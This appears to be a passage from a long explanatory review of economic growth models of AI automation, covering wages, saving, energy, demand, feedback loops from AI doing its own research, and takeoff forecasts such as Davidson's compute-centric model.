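If a machine worker costs $300,000 and α is 0.4, that happens once each person has more than $200,000 of equipment to work with. Ordinary technical progress raises wages and equipment per worker, so the economy eventually reaches that level even if machine workers never become cheaper. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point. Their argument doesn't establish when, and it assumes that somebody can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed price.

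Machines might also become able to build machines before they can replace people in consumer services. Jones and Tonetti's single-product model can't represent this, but Trammell and Korinek model consumption and machine-building separately. If σ between capital and labour is 1 in consumer services and α is 0.4, a capital stock growing by 20 percent a year makes consumption grow by 8 percent a year, and the labour share stays constant. If σ is below 1, people's own productivity continues to limit consumption, which could grow at an almost ordinary rate even while the capital stock grows explosively.

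### Wages when computing power can replace a worker

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, which Restrepo calls bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work. A worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

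Suppose an AI system can do an hour of an accountant's work with computing power that could earn $10 doing something else. No firm would pay an accountant more than $10 an hour. Pay would depend on how much computation a job takes instead of how long people train for it, so a furniture mover could earn more than an accountant.

Restrepo's result holds only if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are only close substitutes, wages keep rising with output. With an elasticity of substitution of 5 between capital and labour, a 32-fold rise in output doubles the wage, although labour's share of income falls to a sixteenth of its previous level.

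Wages can also fall because workers lose their equipment. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, investors choose between robots that work alone and tools that people use, such as delivery vans. When the robots improve, investors move money from tools to robots until both earn the same return. If tools account for a third of the income in the human sector, doubling the robots' efficiency lowers the wage by 29 percent. Wages rise only if people's productivity improves fast enough to make up for this.

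A falling labour share is therefore a poor guide to wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the labour share. In the ten-task economy, increasing the number of machines from thirty to ninety lowers the wage-maximising labour share from 75 to 62 percent.

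These models mostly assume full employment at whatever wage results. If computing could do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, the accountant would keep working for $2 an hour. Real people would stop working if they could live on savings, relatives or benefits, and a minimum wage would make it illegal to hire them at that wage. Once machines do nearly everything, these people would lose their wages but total output would hardly fall, because their work added so little to it.

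### How quickly people supply capital

Even with today's partial automation, wages depend on how readily people build machines. Korinek and colleagues represent this with a supply schedule:

$$\Delta \ln K = \varepsilon \, \Delta \ln r$$

If the rental rate on capital rises by 1 percent, the capital stock increases by ε percent, where ε is set at 3. Without AI, investors earn 6.5 percent a year after depreciation. If that return rises to 7.5 percent, the capital stock increases by about 26 percent.

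The schedule determines who gets the productivity gain. With 60 percent of income going to labour and 40 percent to capital,

$$0.6\,\Delta \ln w + 0.4\,\Delta \ln r \approx \Delta \ln \text{TFP}$$

so each 1 percent rise in the rental rate costs workers two-thirds of a percent of their wage. In the substantial scenario, wages would rise by 5.5 percent if firms could rent any amount of capital at the old price. But firms bid up the rental rate by 4.6 percent, and wages rise by only 1.9 percent. (The published figure, which includes unemployment, is 2.1 percent.)

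Wages fall if capital is slow to arrive and automation saves little compared with the pay it shifts to machines. In the full-employment version of the model, the average wage falls below its path without AI if ε is under about 0.9 in the modest scenario, 1.7 in the substantial one and 2.1 in the extreme one. The table gives results for the extreme scenario in 2030, relative to an economy without AI.

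| Elasticity of capital supply (ε) | Average wage | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | +29% |
| 2 | −1% | +38% |
| 3 (the value used) | +7% | +43% |
| 6 | +16% | +50% |
| no limit | +29% | +58% |

The evidence for 3 is thin. Korinek and colleagues start from a study by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, whose model implies about 6, and halve it because the economy in that model takes decades to adjust. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than the value implied by five years of saving at historical rates. They defend it by arguing that the new capital is mostly computing equipment, which investors worldwide finance and which takes a year or two to build.

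In the published extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent bigger than without AI. Capital is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra machines are worth about two years of GDP. People have to build them in three and a half years, on top of ordinary investment. If they can't build them that fast, ε is lower, and the wage gain in the extreme scenario may disappear.

Korinek and colleagues expect workers to receive the whole gain in the long run, because more saving eventually brings the return on capital back to normal. This is reasonable as long as production needs human labour. But when machines can do all work, adding another machine no longer lowers the return on the others, so more saving cannot bring that return down. The long-run result therefore depends on labour remaining scarce, and is least reliable under full automation, the case that worries people most.

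### Where the saving comes from

In the simple economy of machines, growth before depreciation is proportional to the saving rate, so a modeller who fixes the saving rate largely fixes the growth rate too. Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026) examines this problem. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports two of his simulations with the same path of technology. Growth reaches 11.7 percent a year if households choose how much to save, and 2.2 percent if the saving rate stays at 23 percent, his benchmark for the United States in 2025.

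In the simple economy, if machines wear out at 5 percent a year and a saving rate of 23 percent produces growth of 2.2 percent, then growth of 11.7 percent requires a saving rate of about 53 percent. China has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for much of this century, so a very high rate isn't absurd, but Americans have never come close to it in peacetime.

Fernández-Villaverde attributes most of the increase to capital's growing share of income. Kaldor proposed in the 1950s that saving depends on how income is split between wages and profits. For example, if workers save 5 percent of their income and owners save 40 percent, a country saves 19 percent of its income under the usual split of 60 percent to workers and 40 percent to owners. At the same saving rates, it saves 33 percent if owners receive 80 percent of income. For the country to save 53 percent, owners with that share would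 have to save about two-thirds of their income if workers saved nothing.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) tests whether an economy of machines can finance itself, meaning that it generates enough saving to cover the investment it needs to continue. For example, if machines earn their owners 15 percent of the machines' value each year and wear out at 5 percent a year, the owners must save a third of that income to keep the same number of machines, and more to add any.

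Economists disagree about whether automation raises saving. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages. But other models give most of the capital to retirees, who spend it. In Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues' *Robots Are Us* (2017), software lasts, so existing programs reduce the demand for new programmers. Their pay falls, they save less, and the country can end up with less capital and lower output. Redistribution aimed at particular skills and generations can prevent this, but making all technology open source can make it worse.

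Saving also has to outpace the losses that automation causes. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case in which AI raises saving, capital and consumption together. That result requires a larger productivity gain and much less obsolescence of existing equipment than in the model's baseline.

Falling saving probably would not stop a growth explosion already under way. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology keeps raising the return on capital, households with standard preferences cannot cut their saving fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating. *Data-Driven Automation* proves that capital and data are enough for explosive growth, without counting any contribution from human labour, but the proof requires the saving rate to stay above some positive floor. These proofs concern the long run, while the gap between 2.2 and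 11.7 percent could matter within a few years.

More saving hurts households that own nothing and live hand to mouth. In Fernández-Villaverde's benchmark, their loss is equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. He estimates that the government could keep their consumption on trend for a time at a cost of no more than a fifth of GDP. If all the money came from investment, growth in the simple economy above would fall by about 6 percentage points, so the effect on growth depends heavily on who pays for the support.

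### Land and energy

Machines also need land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek add land to the economy of machines by assuming that it always receives 5 percent of income. Output then grows in the long run at

$$\frac{g_A}{1 - 0.95} = 20\, g_A$$

where g_A is the growth of productivity. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in Zeira's model when machines do a third of the tasks.

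The economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year and people save 25 percent, growth begins at about 4 percent and takes about eighty years to reach 10 percent. If a dollar of capital produces 67 cents from the start, growth begins at 12 percent. Growth this century therefore depends more on how productive the machines are than on the long-run formula.

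Land has a worse effect on wages than on output. If machines and people are perfect substitutes and only machines improve, wages fall, because both compete for the same land. With land's share at 5 percent, wages still rise if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 20.

The constant 5 percent share is an assumption. Trammell and Korinek support it with evidence that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising. They add that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. If energy use grew by 20 percent a year, however, it would reach that rate in about 47 years.

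An energy shortage could slow growth much sooner. Firms find it hard to replace energy with other inputs in the short run, but easier over longer periods, when they can change their equipment. They would have little time to do that in an economy that doubles every three years, so estimates from decades of slow growth may understate how much scarce energy would limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the resources people use now could not produce thirty times as much GDP. GDP would grow that much within a century at 3.5 percent a year, and within thirteen years at 30 percent.

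### Who buys the output

Growth models usually assume that firms invest whatever households save, so there is demand for everything the economy can produce. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* drops this assumption in a story about an island whose ten owners each want at most ten fish and ten coconuts. The workers who pick the coconuts also buy food with their wages, until a machine replaces them and they earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners want only 200 in total, so output falls.

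The story holds only if the owners want nothing else. If they wanted bigger houses, private spacecraft or more machines, their spending would keep the machines in use. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that an economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", with no need for human customers. Full automation therefore doesn't have to reduce demand in the long run, though an economy that mostly builds machines for their owners would do little for anyone else.

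A slump during the transition is more plausible. Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises what firms can produce but shifts income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. The central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. But AI also worsens the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, and weak demand may require an interest rate below zero, which the central bank can't easily set.

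Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants who join the workforce. The comparison works for production but not for demand, because immigrants spend their wages in local shops, while a robot's earnings go to its owner. *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* argues that AI is already limiting people's ability to buy what it can produce. Its forecast that the US will lose 2 million jobs in two years came from ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence.

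Interest rates would help show which account is right. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, the after-inflation yield on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation arrives, because machines are such a good investment. Fornaro and Wolf expect weak demand to push interest rates down. In Jacobs's *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labour share* (2025), automation moves income to rich households that save more, which lowers interest rates and makes further automation cheaper. On 20 October 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.77 percent after inflation. Investors evidently did not expect a jump like the one in Fernández-Villaverde's model soon, though they may be wrong.

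### The arguments of 2023 and what has changed

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth, which they defined as 30 percent a year. They gave three reasons to expect it. First, if AI can do human work, people can expand the labour force by investing, and a larger labour force also produces more ideas. Second, the number of AI workers could grow very fast. Third, automating many tasks within a short time would raise output sharply, even if growth later slowed.

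They considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation. They found most unlikely to be decisive, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of explosive growth. They also reported that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all work, whether returns to scale are constant or increasing.

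Later research has made some of these arguments more precise. In simulations with GATE's default settings, Epoch AI found that growth could exceed 20 percent when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent required automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The result depends on GATE's enormous early investment, so it doesn't show how fast the economy would grow with ordinary saving. Jones and Tonetti have since estimated how much unautomated tasks held back growth in the past. The models still largely omit regulation.

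Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would already double income in about fifteen years. In their view, double-digit growth needs all of the following:

- fast automation across the whole economy;
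- continued high spending on the things that AI automates;
- buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest;
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value;
- explosive technological progress because AI does research.

The last condition is too strong, because an economy that saves 25 percent of its output grows by 20 percent without new technology if its machines each year produce as much as they cost. The first three are harder to dismiss, and none of the models here shows that they will hold. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

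## Research done by AI, and the feedback loop most models leave out

One of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is explosive technological progress driven by AI doing research. Most economic models of automation can't be used to test this condition, because they either include no research or have its pace set in advance.

Two models that do include research produce very different results. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues simulate, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by 0.6 percent by 2030. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate a singularity, a point at which the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. Korinek is an author of both papers. Both use the same kind of equation for new ideas, but they differ in how AI affects the research that goes into that equation.

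### The equation for new ideas

The equation comes from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot A = \nu R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ is the number of new ideas per year, R is research effort and ν is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice as many new ideas. If λ is 0.5, it produces only 41 percent more, because teams working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

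The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is positive, they make the next idea easier to find, as when a better microscope helps biologists. When φ is negative, they make it harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. But even a positive φ doesn't guarantee steady growth, since the growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{\nu R^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

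and this falls as A rises unless φ is at least 1 or research effort keeps increasing. Economists call growth with φ below 1 semi-endogenous. In the long run,

$$\text{growth of ideas} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times \text{growth of research effort}$$

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 2.86, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and others, so their return to research is 0.35. Permanently doubling research effort then raises the stock of ideas by 27 percent in the long run. Once the stock has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes more than seven times the original effort.

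### Why research adds so little by 2030

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. AI can increase research spending only by increasing GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030, so research spending is too.

If the budget stayed that much larger forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than it would have been without AI. But most of the extra GDP arrives after 2027, and ideas take decades to accumulate. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger, which accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the scenario's 13.4 percent rise in TFP.

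The small budget increase matters as much as the slow accumulation of ideas. If AI had instead tripled research effort in mid-2026, the stock of ideas under the same equation would be about 10 percent higher by the start of 2030. With a tenfold increase, it would be 36 percent higher.

The model has no separate sector for AI research. New ideas make people more productive but don't automate anything or improve AI, so the model leaves out the loop in which better AI improves research, which in turn improves AI. Korinek and colleagues say this omission probably makes their result a lower bound. Leaving out the loop is a reasonable approximation for drug research, where trials take years however clever the researchers are, but a poor one for AI research, where AI can do much of the work and each success makes it better at the next task.

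### Full automation of research may not be enough

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a set of tasks that are complements. A one-time increase in the share of tasks that are automated raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because human researchers become the scarce input.

Steady automation has a larger effect, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5 and machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, effective research effort grows by 4 percent a year with no new researchers. If 1 − φ is 2.86, ideas then grow by 1.4 percent a year.

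Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Automating all production of goods is enough for Type I if technology keeps improving. Automating all research can produce Type II, but their proof requires φ to be above zero. In the simplest version the date is

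$$t^* = \frac{1}{\phi\, g_0}$$

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With φ at 0.5 and initial growth of 2 percent, the singularity comes after 100 years.

They also show that a singularity doesn't require full automation if the elasticity between tasks is 1. In that case the condition, in a slightly simplified form, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{\beta}{1-\phi} > 1$$

where α is the share of ordinary tasks that machines do and β is the share of research tasks. Bloom's estimate for the whole economy, measured in units of TFP, puts 1 − φ at 3.1. At that value, automating all research would not cause a singularity if machines did only 40 percent of ordinary work, because the left side would be 0.54. Machines would have to do more than 68 percent of ordinary work, however much of the research they did.

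AI might even reduce growth if some research steps can only be done by people. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues show that AI could make it easier for rivals to take an inventor's business. People would then have less reason to invest in the human part of research, and growth could slow or stop.

### When AI progress keeps speeding up

These results use one stock of ideas for the whole economy, but researchers have improved AI software much faster than the average technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies Jones's equation to AI alone. In this version, A is algorithmic efficiency, so if A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability.

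They ask whether AI progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. The answer follows from tracing a 1 percent rise in efficiency around the loop:

1. More efficient algorithms raise AI capability by c percent.
2. Each 1 percent of extra capability raises research effort by u percent, so effort rises by c × u percent.
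3. The extra effort raises the rate of new improvements by λ × c × u percent.
4. The higher level of efficiency also changes that rate directly, by φ percent.

The growth rate of A is new improvements divided by A, and A itself has risen by 1 percent. Growth therefore speeds up only if improvements rise by more than 1 percent:

$$\phi + \lambda u c > 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} \times u \times c > 1$$

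The second form, which assumes φ is below 1, calculates the strength of the loop by multiplying the return to research by the two links that run through AI.

The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes when human researchers and computing power stay fixed. In every column, the first doubling takes eight months, λ is 1 and φ is 0.

| Doubling | No help from AI | Loop strength 0.6 | Loop strength 1 | Loop strength 1.3 |
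|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 16 | 10.6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Third | 32 | 13.9 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Fifth | 128 | 24.3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Tenth | 4,096 | 97 | 8 | 1.2 |

At a feedback strength of 0.6, AI makes research far faster, but progress still slows over time. At 1.3, progress accelerates, and efficiency doubles so quickly that it would become infinite after about 43 months.

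Even if a machine did all the research, each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that progress slowed down. So it doesn't follow that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, as I. J. Good wrote in 1965.

### Nine percent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from three numbers, including the return to research. They put this return at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power for experiments. That is about three times the return in the model of the whole economy. The values GATE uses for software research imply a return of 0.44.

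Capability here is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. If outside inputs stay fixed, those 7 points must triple research effort, or the next tripling of efficiency will take longer. That is about 15 percent more research effort per point.

The third number is how much research effort actually rises with each point. Nobody has measured it directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Anthropic launched its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9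 percent per point, which is below the threshold and implies a loop strength of 0.56.

The result is inconclusive because plausible changes to the inputs can raise or lower it substantially. The table gives gains in log points, as the published figures do.

| Assumption | Gain per index point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9 | 15 |
| AI doubles staff productivity instead of quadrupling it | 4 | 15 |
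| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 3 | 15 |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 17 | 15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9 | 7 |

The second and third rows are at least as plausible as the published estimate. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier study put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

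The fourth row is a reason not to rely on an average over the whole period. AI probably added little to research at first and much more later, so the latest gain per point could be well above 9 percent. The tenfold figure in the last row is also a published estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. It's likely, but not certain, that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

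### Other research sectors, and money

AI research uses other technologies besides AI software. Better chips run more AI researchers, which can design even better chips, and both the chips and the researchers speed up software research. Davidson and colleagues model such links as a network of research sectors, in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

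Growth in two sectors can accelerate together even if it would slow in each sector alone. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises the rate of new improvements by 0.7 percent in the same technology and by 0.4 percent in the other. Each sector's own effect, 0.7, is below the threshold of 1. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent, improvements in each arrive 1.1 percent faster, so both growth rates rise.

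Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. They add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

The singularity within six years depends on these assumptions:

- AI does all software research. The simulation shows what happens after that, so it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do it.
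- AI also does 5 percent of the research work in other sectors.
- Recent trends in AI progress are a good guide to how research will respond at speeds nobody has observed.
- Nothing puts an upper limit on technology before growth becomes infinite.

The 5 percent could be decisive. As Ord explains, Davidson and colleagues measure AI by its efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. If those researchers do all the work, the strength of the software loop equals the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1 puts software research exactly on the borderline, where a small contribution from hardware or extra spending is enough to start an acceleration. With GATE's value of 0.44, the other sectors would have to contribute far more.

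Money could also strengthen the loop within a single company. In Cunningham and colleagues' model with economic feedback, a better AI system earns revenue, which pays for more computing power to train the next one. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, this second loop has to supply the other 0.44 for a total of 1. Each additional index point would then need to raise the company's budget by about 7 percent, or less if the company also spends some of the money on experiments.

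This is plausible for a while, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but it could not last long without much faster growth in the rest of the economy. If spending started at $200 billion and tripled every year, it would exceed the world's current annual output within six years. So far the wider economy has responded little. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

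### More AI researchers or better ones

Most models of the feedback loop treat a million mediocre researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's task model of AI research separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. With an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, his equation gives the following research output, relative to human researchers working alone.

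| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90 percent | AI can do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | no limit |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited copies make research less than six times as fast, because people still have to do the rest. But a company with just enough chips to match its human staff would only double its research output, even if its AI could do every task.

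An acceleration therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return for capability is the number of times the limit that human-only tasks place on research doubles for the same increase in effort.

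He estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. He assumes that the lengths of research tasks are distributed so that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks that only people can do. The estimate could be too high if the remaining tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

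The efficiency return is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When all the inputs vary, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and learning its true value would remove more uncertainty than learning all the other inputs together.

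Tadepalli's model covers only the thinking in AI research and leaves out the computing power for experiments and training. The model therefore omits one of the most likely reasons for the loop to fail, so the 49 percent is not a forecast.

### Experiments, judgement and data

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its computing power for research and development on final training runs, and the rest on experiments.

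Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten while computing power stays the same, research effort rises by only 82 percent. Even unlimited researchers would at most double it. The feedback loop also weakens as researchers are added. At first, 1 percent more researchers raises research effort by 0.5 percent, but after the tenfold increase it raises it by only 0.09 percent.

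If the elasticity were 1, the same tenfold increase would raise research effort by 216 percent, and nothing would limit further gains. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive, so the size of this bottleneck is unknown. If the loop strength is near 1, even a small bottleneck could keep the loop from sustaining itself.

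Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this pattern holds for algorithms in general, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. But developers expected more computing power every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work at large scale. With fixed computing power they might look for different methods, and we can't tell from past data how many they would find.

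Human judgement could be another bottleneck, because researchers have to choose which ideas are worth testing, a skill they often call taste. The evidence on AI's taste is mixed. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another study had AI carry out whole research projects and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. In Anthropic's tests comparing research decisions by people and by Claude, models from 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

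AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development, most likely those whose results it can easily check. If a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved process takes up nearly all the computing power. Progress could then accelerate again if AI learned to improve that process. A spurt might also be limited to the skills AI research needs and have little effect on the rest of the economy.

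Data could limit the loop in a similar way. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Some of this, such as filtering bad text out of the training data, works only once. AI can probably help more with practice problems for training models by trial and error, since it can write new problems and check the answers. Ho and colleagues argue instead that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have, in which case data shouldn't become a bottleneck.

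### How long one round takes

In the accelerating column of the table of doublings, the tenth doubling takes about five weeks. That is possible only if AI can find improvements, build them into a new model and put that model to work within a few weeks. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that a singularity can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

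Progress can accelerate enormously even if every generation takes the same amount of time. Suppose each generation takes three months and squares the efficiency of the last, from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Efficiency grows faster than exponentially but is finite on every date. The standard equation can't produce this pattern, because its power-law form turns all faster-than-exponential growth into a singularity.

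The date of a singularity in any of these models is therefore weak evidence about the real world. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, and takes the date to mean that some limit missing from the equations must apply before then. The models could still be right about the early part of an acceleration, when each generation takes months and can still get shorter.

### Reports from the AI companies

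Anthropic and OpenAI have published signs that AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Both figures are weak evidence of faster progress. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, particularly if AI writes longer programs. OpenAI's figure measures what the company puts into research, and a 100-fold increase could start from almost nothing. The increase does suggest that OpenAI finds AI coding more valuable than some other uses of its scarce chips.

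Google DeepMind's accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development seem to conflict. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

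Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might be just enough to keep progress steady, as in the column of the table where the loop strength is 1. The company's recent gains may also have come too late for the October report. The October account deserves more weight for now because it includes a measurement of progress over time, while the November one is an executive's explanation of the company's success.

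The pace of progress isn't enough to establish whether there is a strong feedback loop, because the companies are also adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies separate these causes by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then comparing how much the teams achieve. The trial would be cheaper with AI labour than with extra people. A company could also ask its managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

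## Takeoff models and the assumptions they add

A takeoff model uses the feedback loop in AI research to forecast dates. The modeller defines full automation, estimates how far today's AI is from it, and assumes that AI speeds up the research that closes the gap. The result is usually a year or the time between two milestones, and seldom a figure for GDP.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built the first full model of this kind for the foundation Open Philanthropy and described it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study, which assumed that AI software and hardware would improve at steady rates until somebody could afford to train human-level AI. Davidson made two main changes. In his model, progress in software and hardware depends on research spending, through the semi-endogenous growth equation,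 and spending rises as human-level AI gets closer. AI also does part of the research before it can do all of it.

Davidson's model defines takeoff as the time between "20%-AI" and "100%-AI". 20%-AI could readily do a fifth of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and 100%-AI could do all of them. His best guess was that 100%-AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI. That increase would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. His median estimate of three years for takeoff implies growth of about 22-fold a year.

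Much of that speed comes from AI automating AI research. Davidson expected that once 20%-AI exists, AI would be doing between 20 and 40 percent of the cognitive work in AI research, which would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. These figures are close to what would result if researchers moved to the remaining tasks, since 1/0.8 is 1.25 and 1/0.6 is 1.67. In his simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

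The 10,000-fold gap is the least certain input. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees probably couldn't do a fifth of our tasks. Training a model three times as big on three times as much data takes about ten times the compute, so the gap might be only tenfold. But people have automated perhaps 80 percent of the cognitive work of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that did not come close to automating the rest. If AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, the gap could be far wider than the brain comparison suggests.

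These probabilities from Davidson are conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100. The second column assumes that such AI needs about 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of his median of 10^36.

| Takeoff takes less than | Davidson's main estimate | With the lower requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

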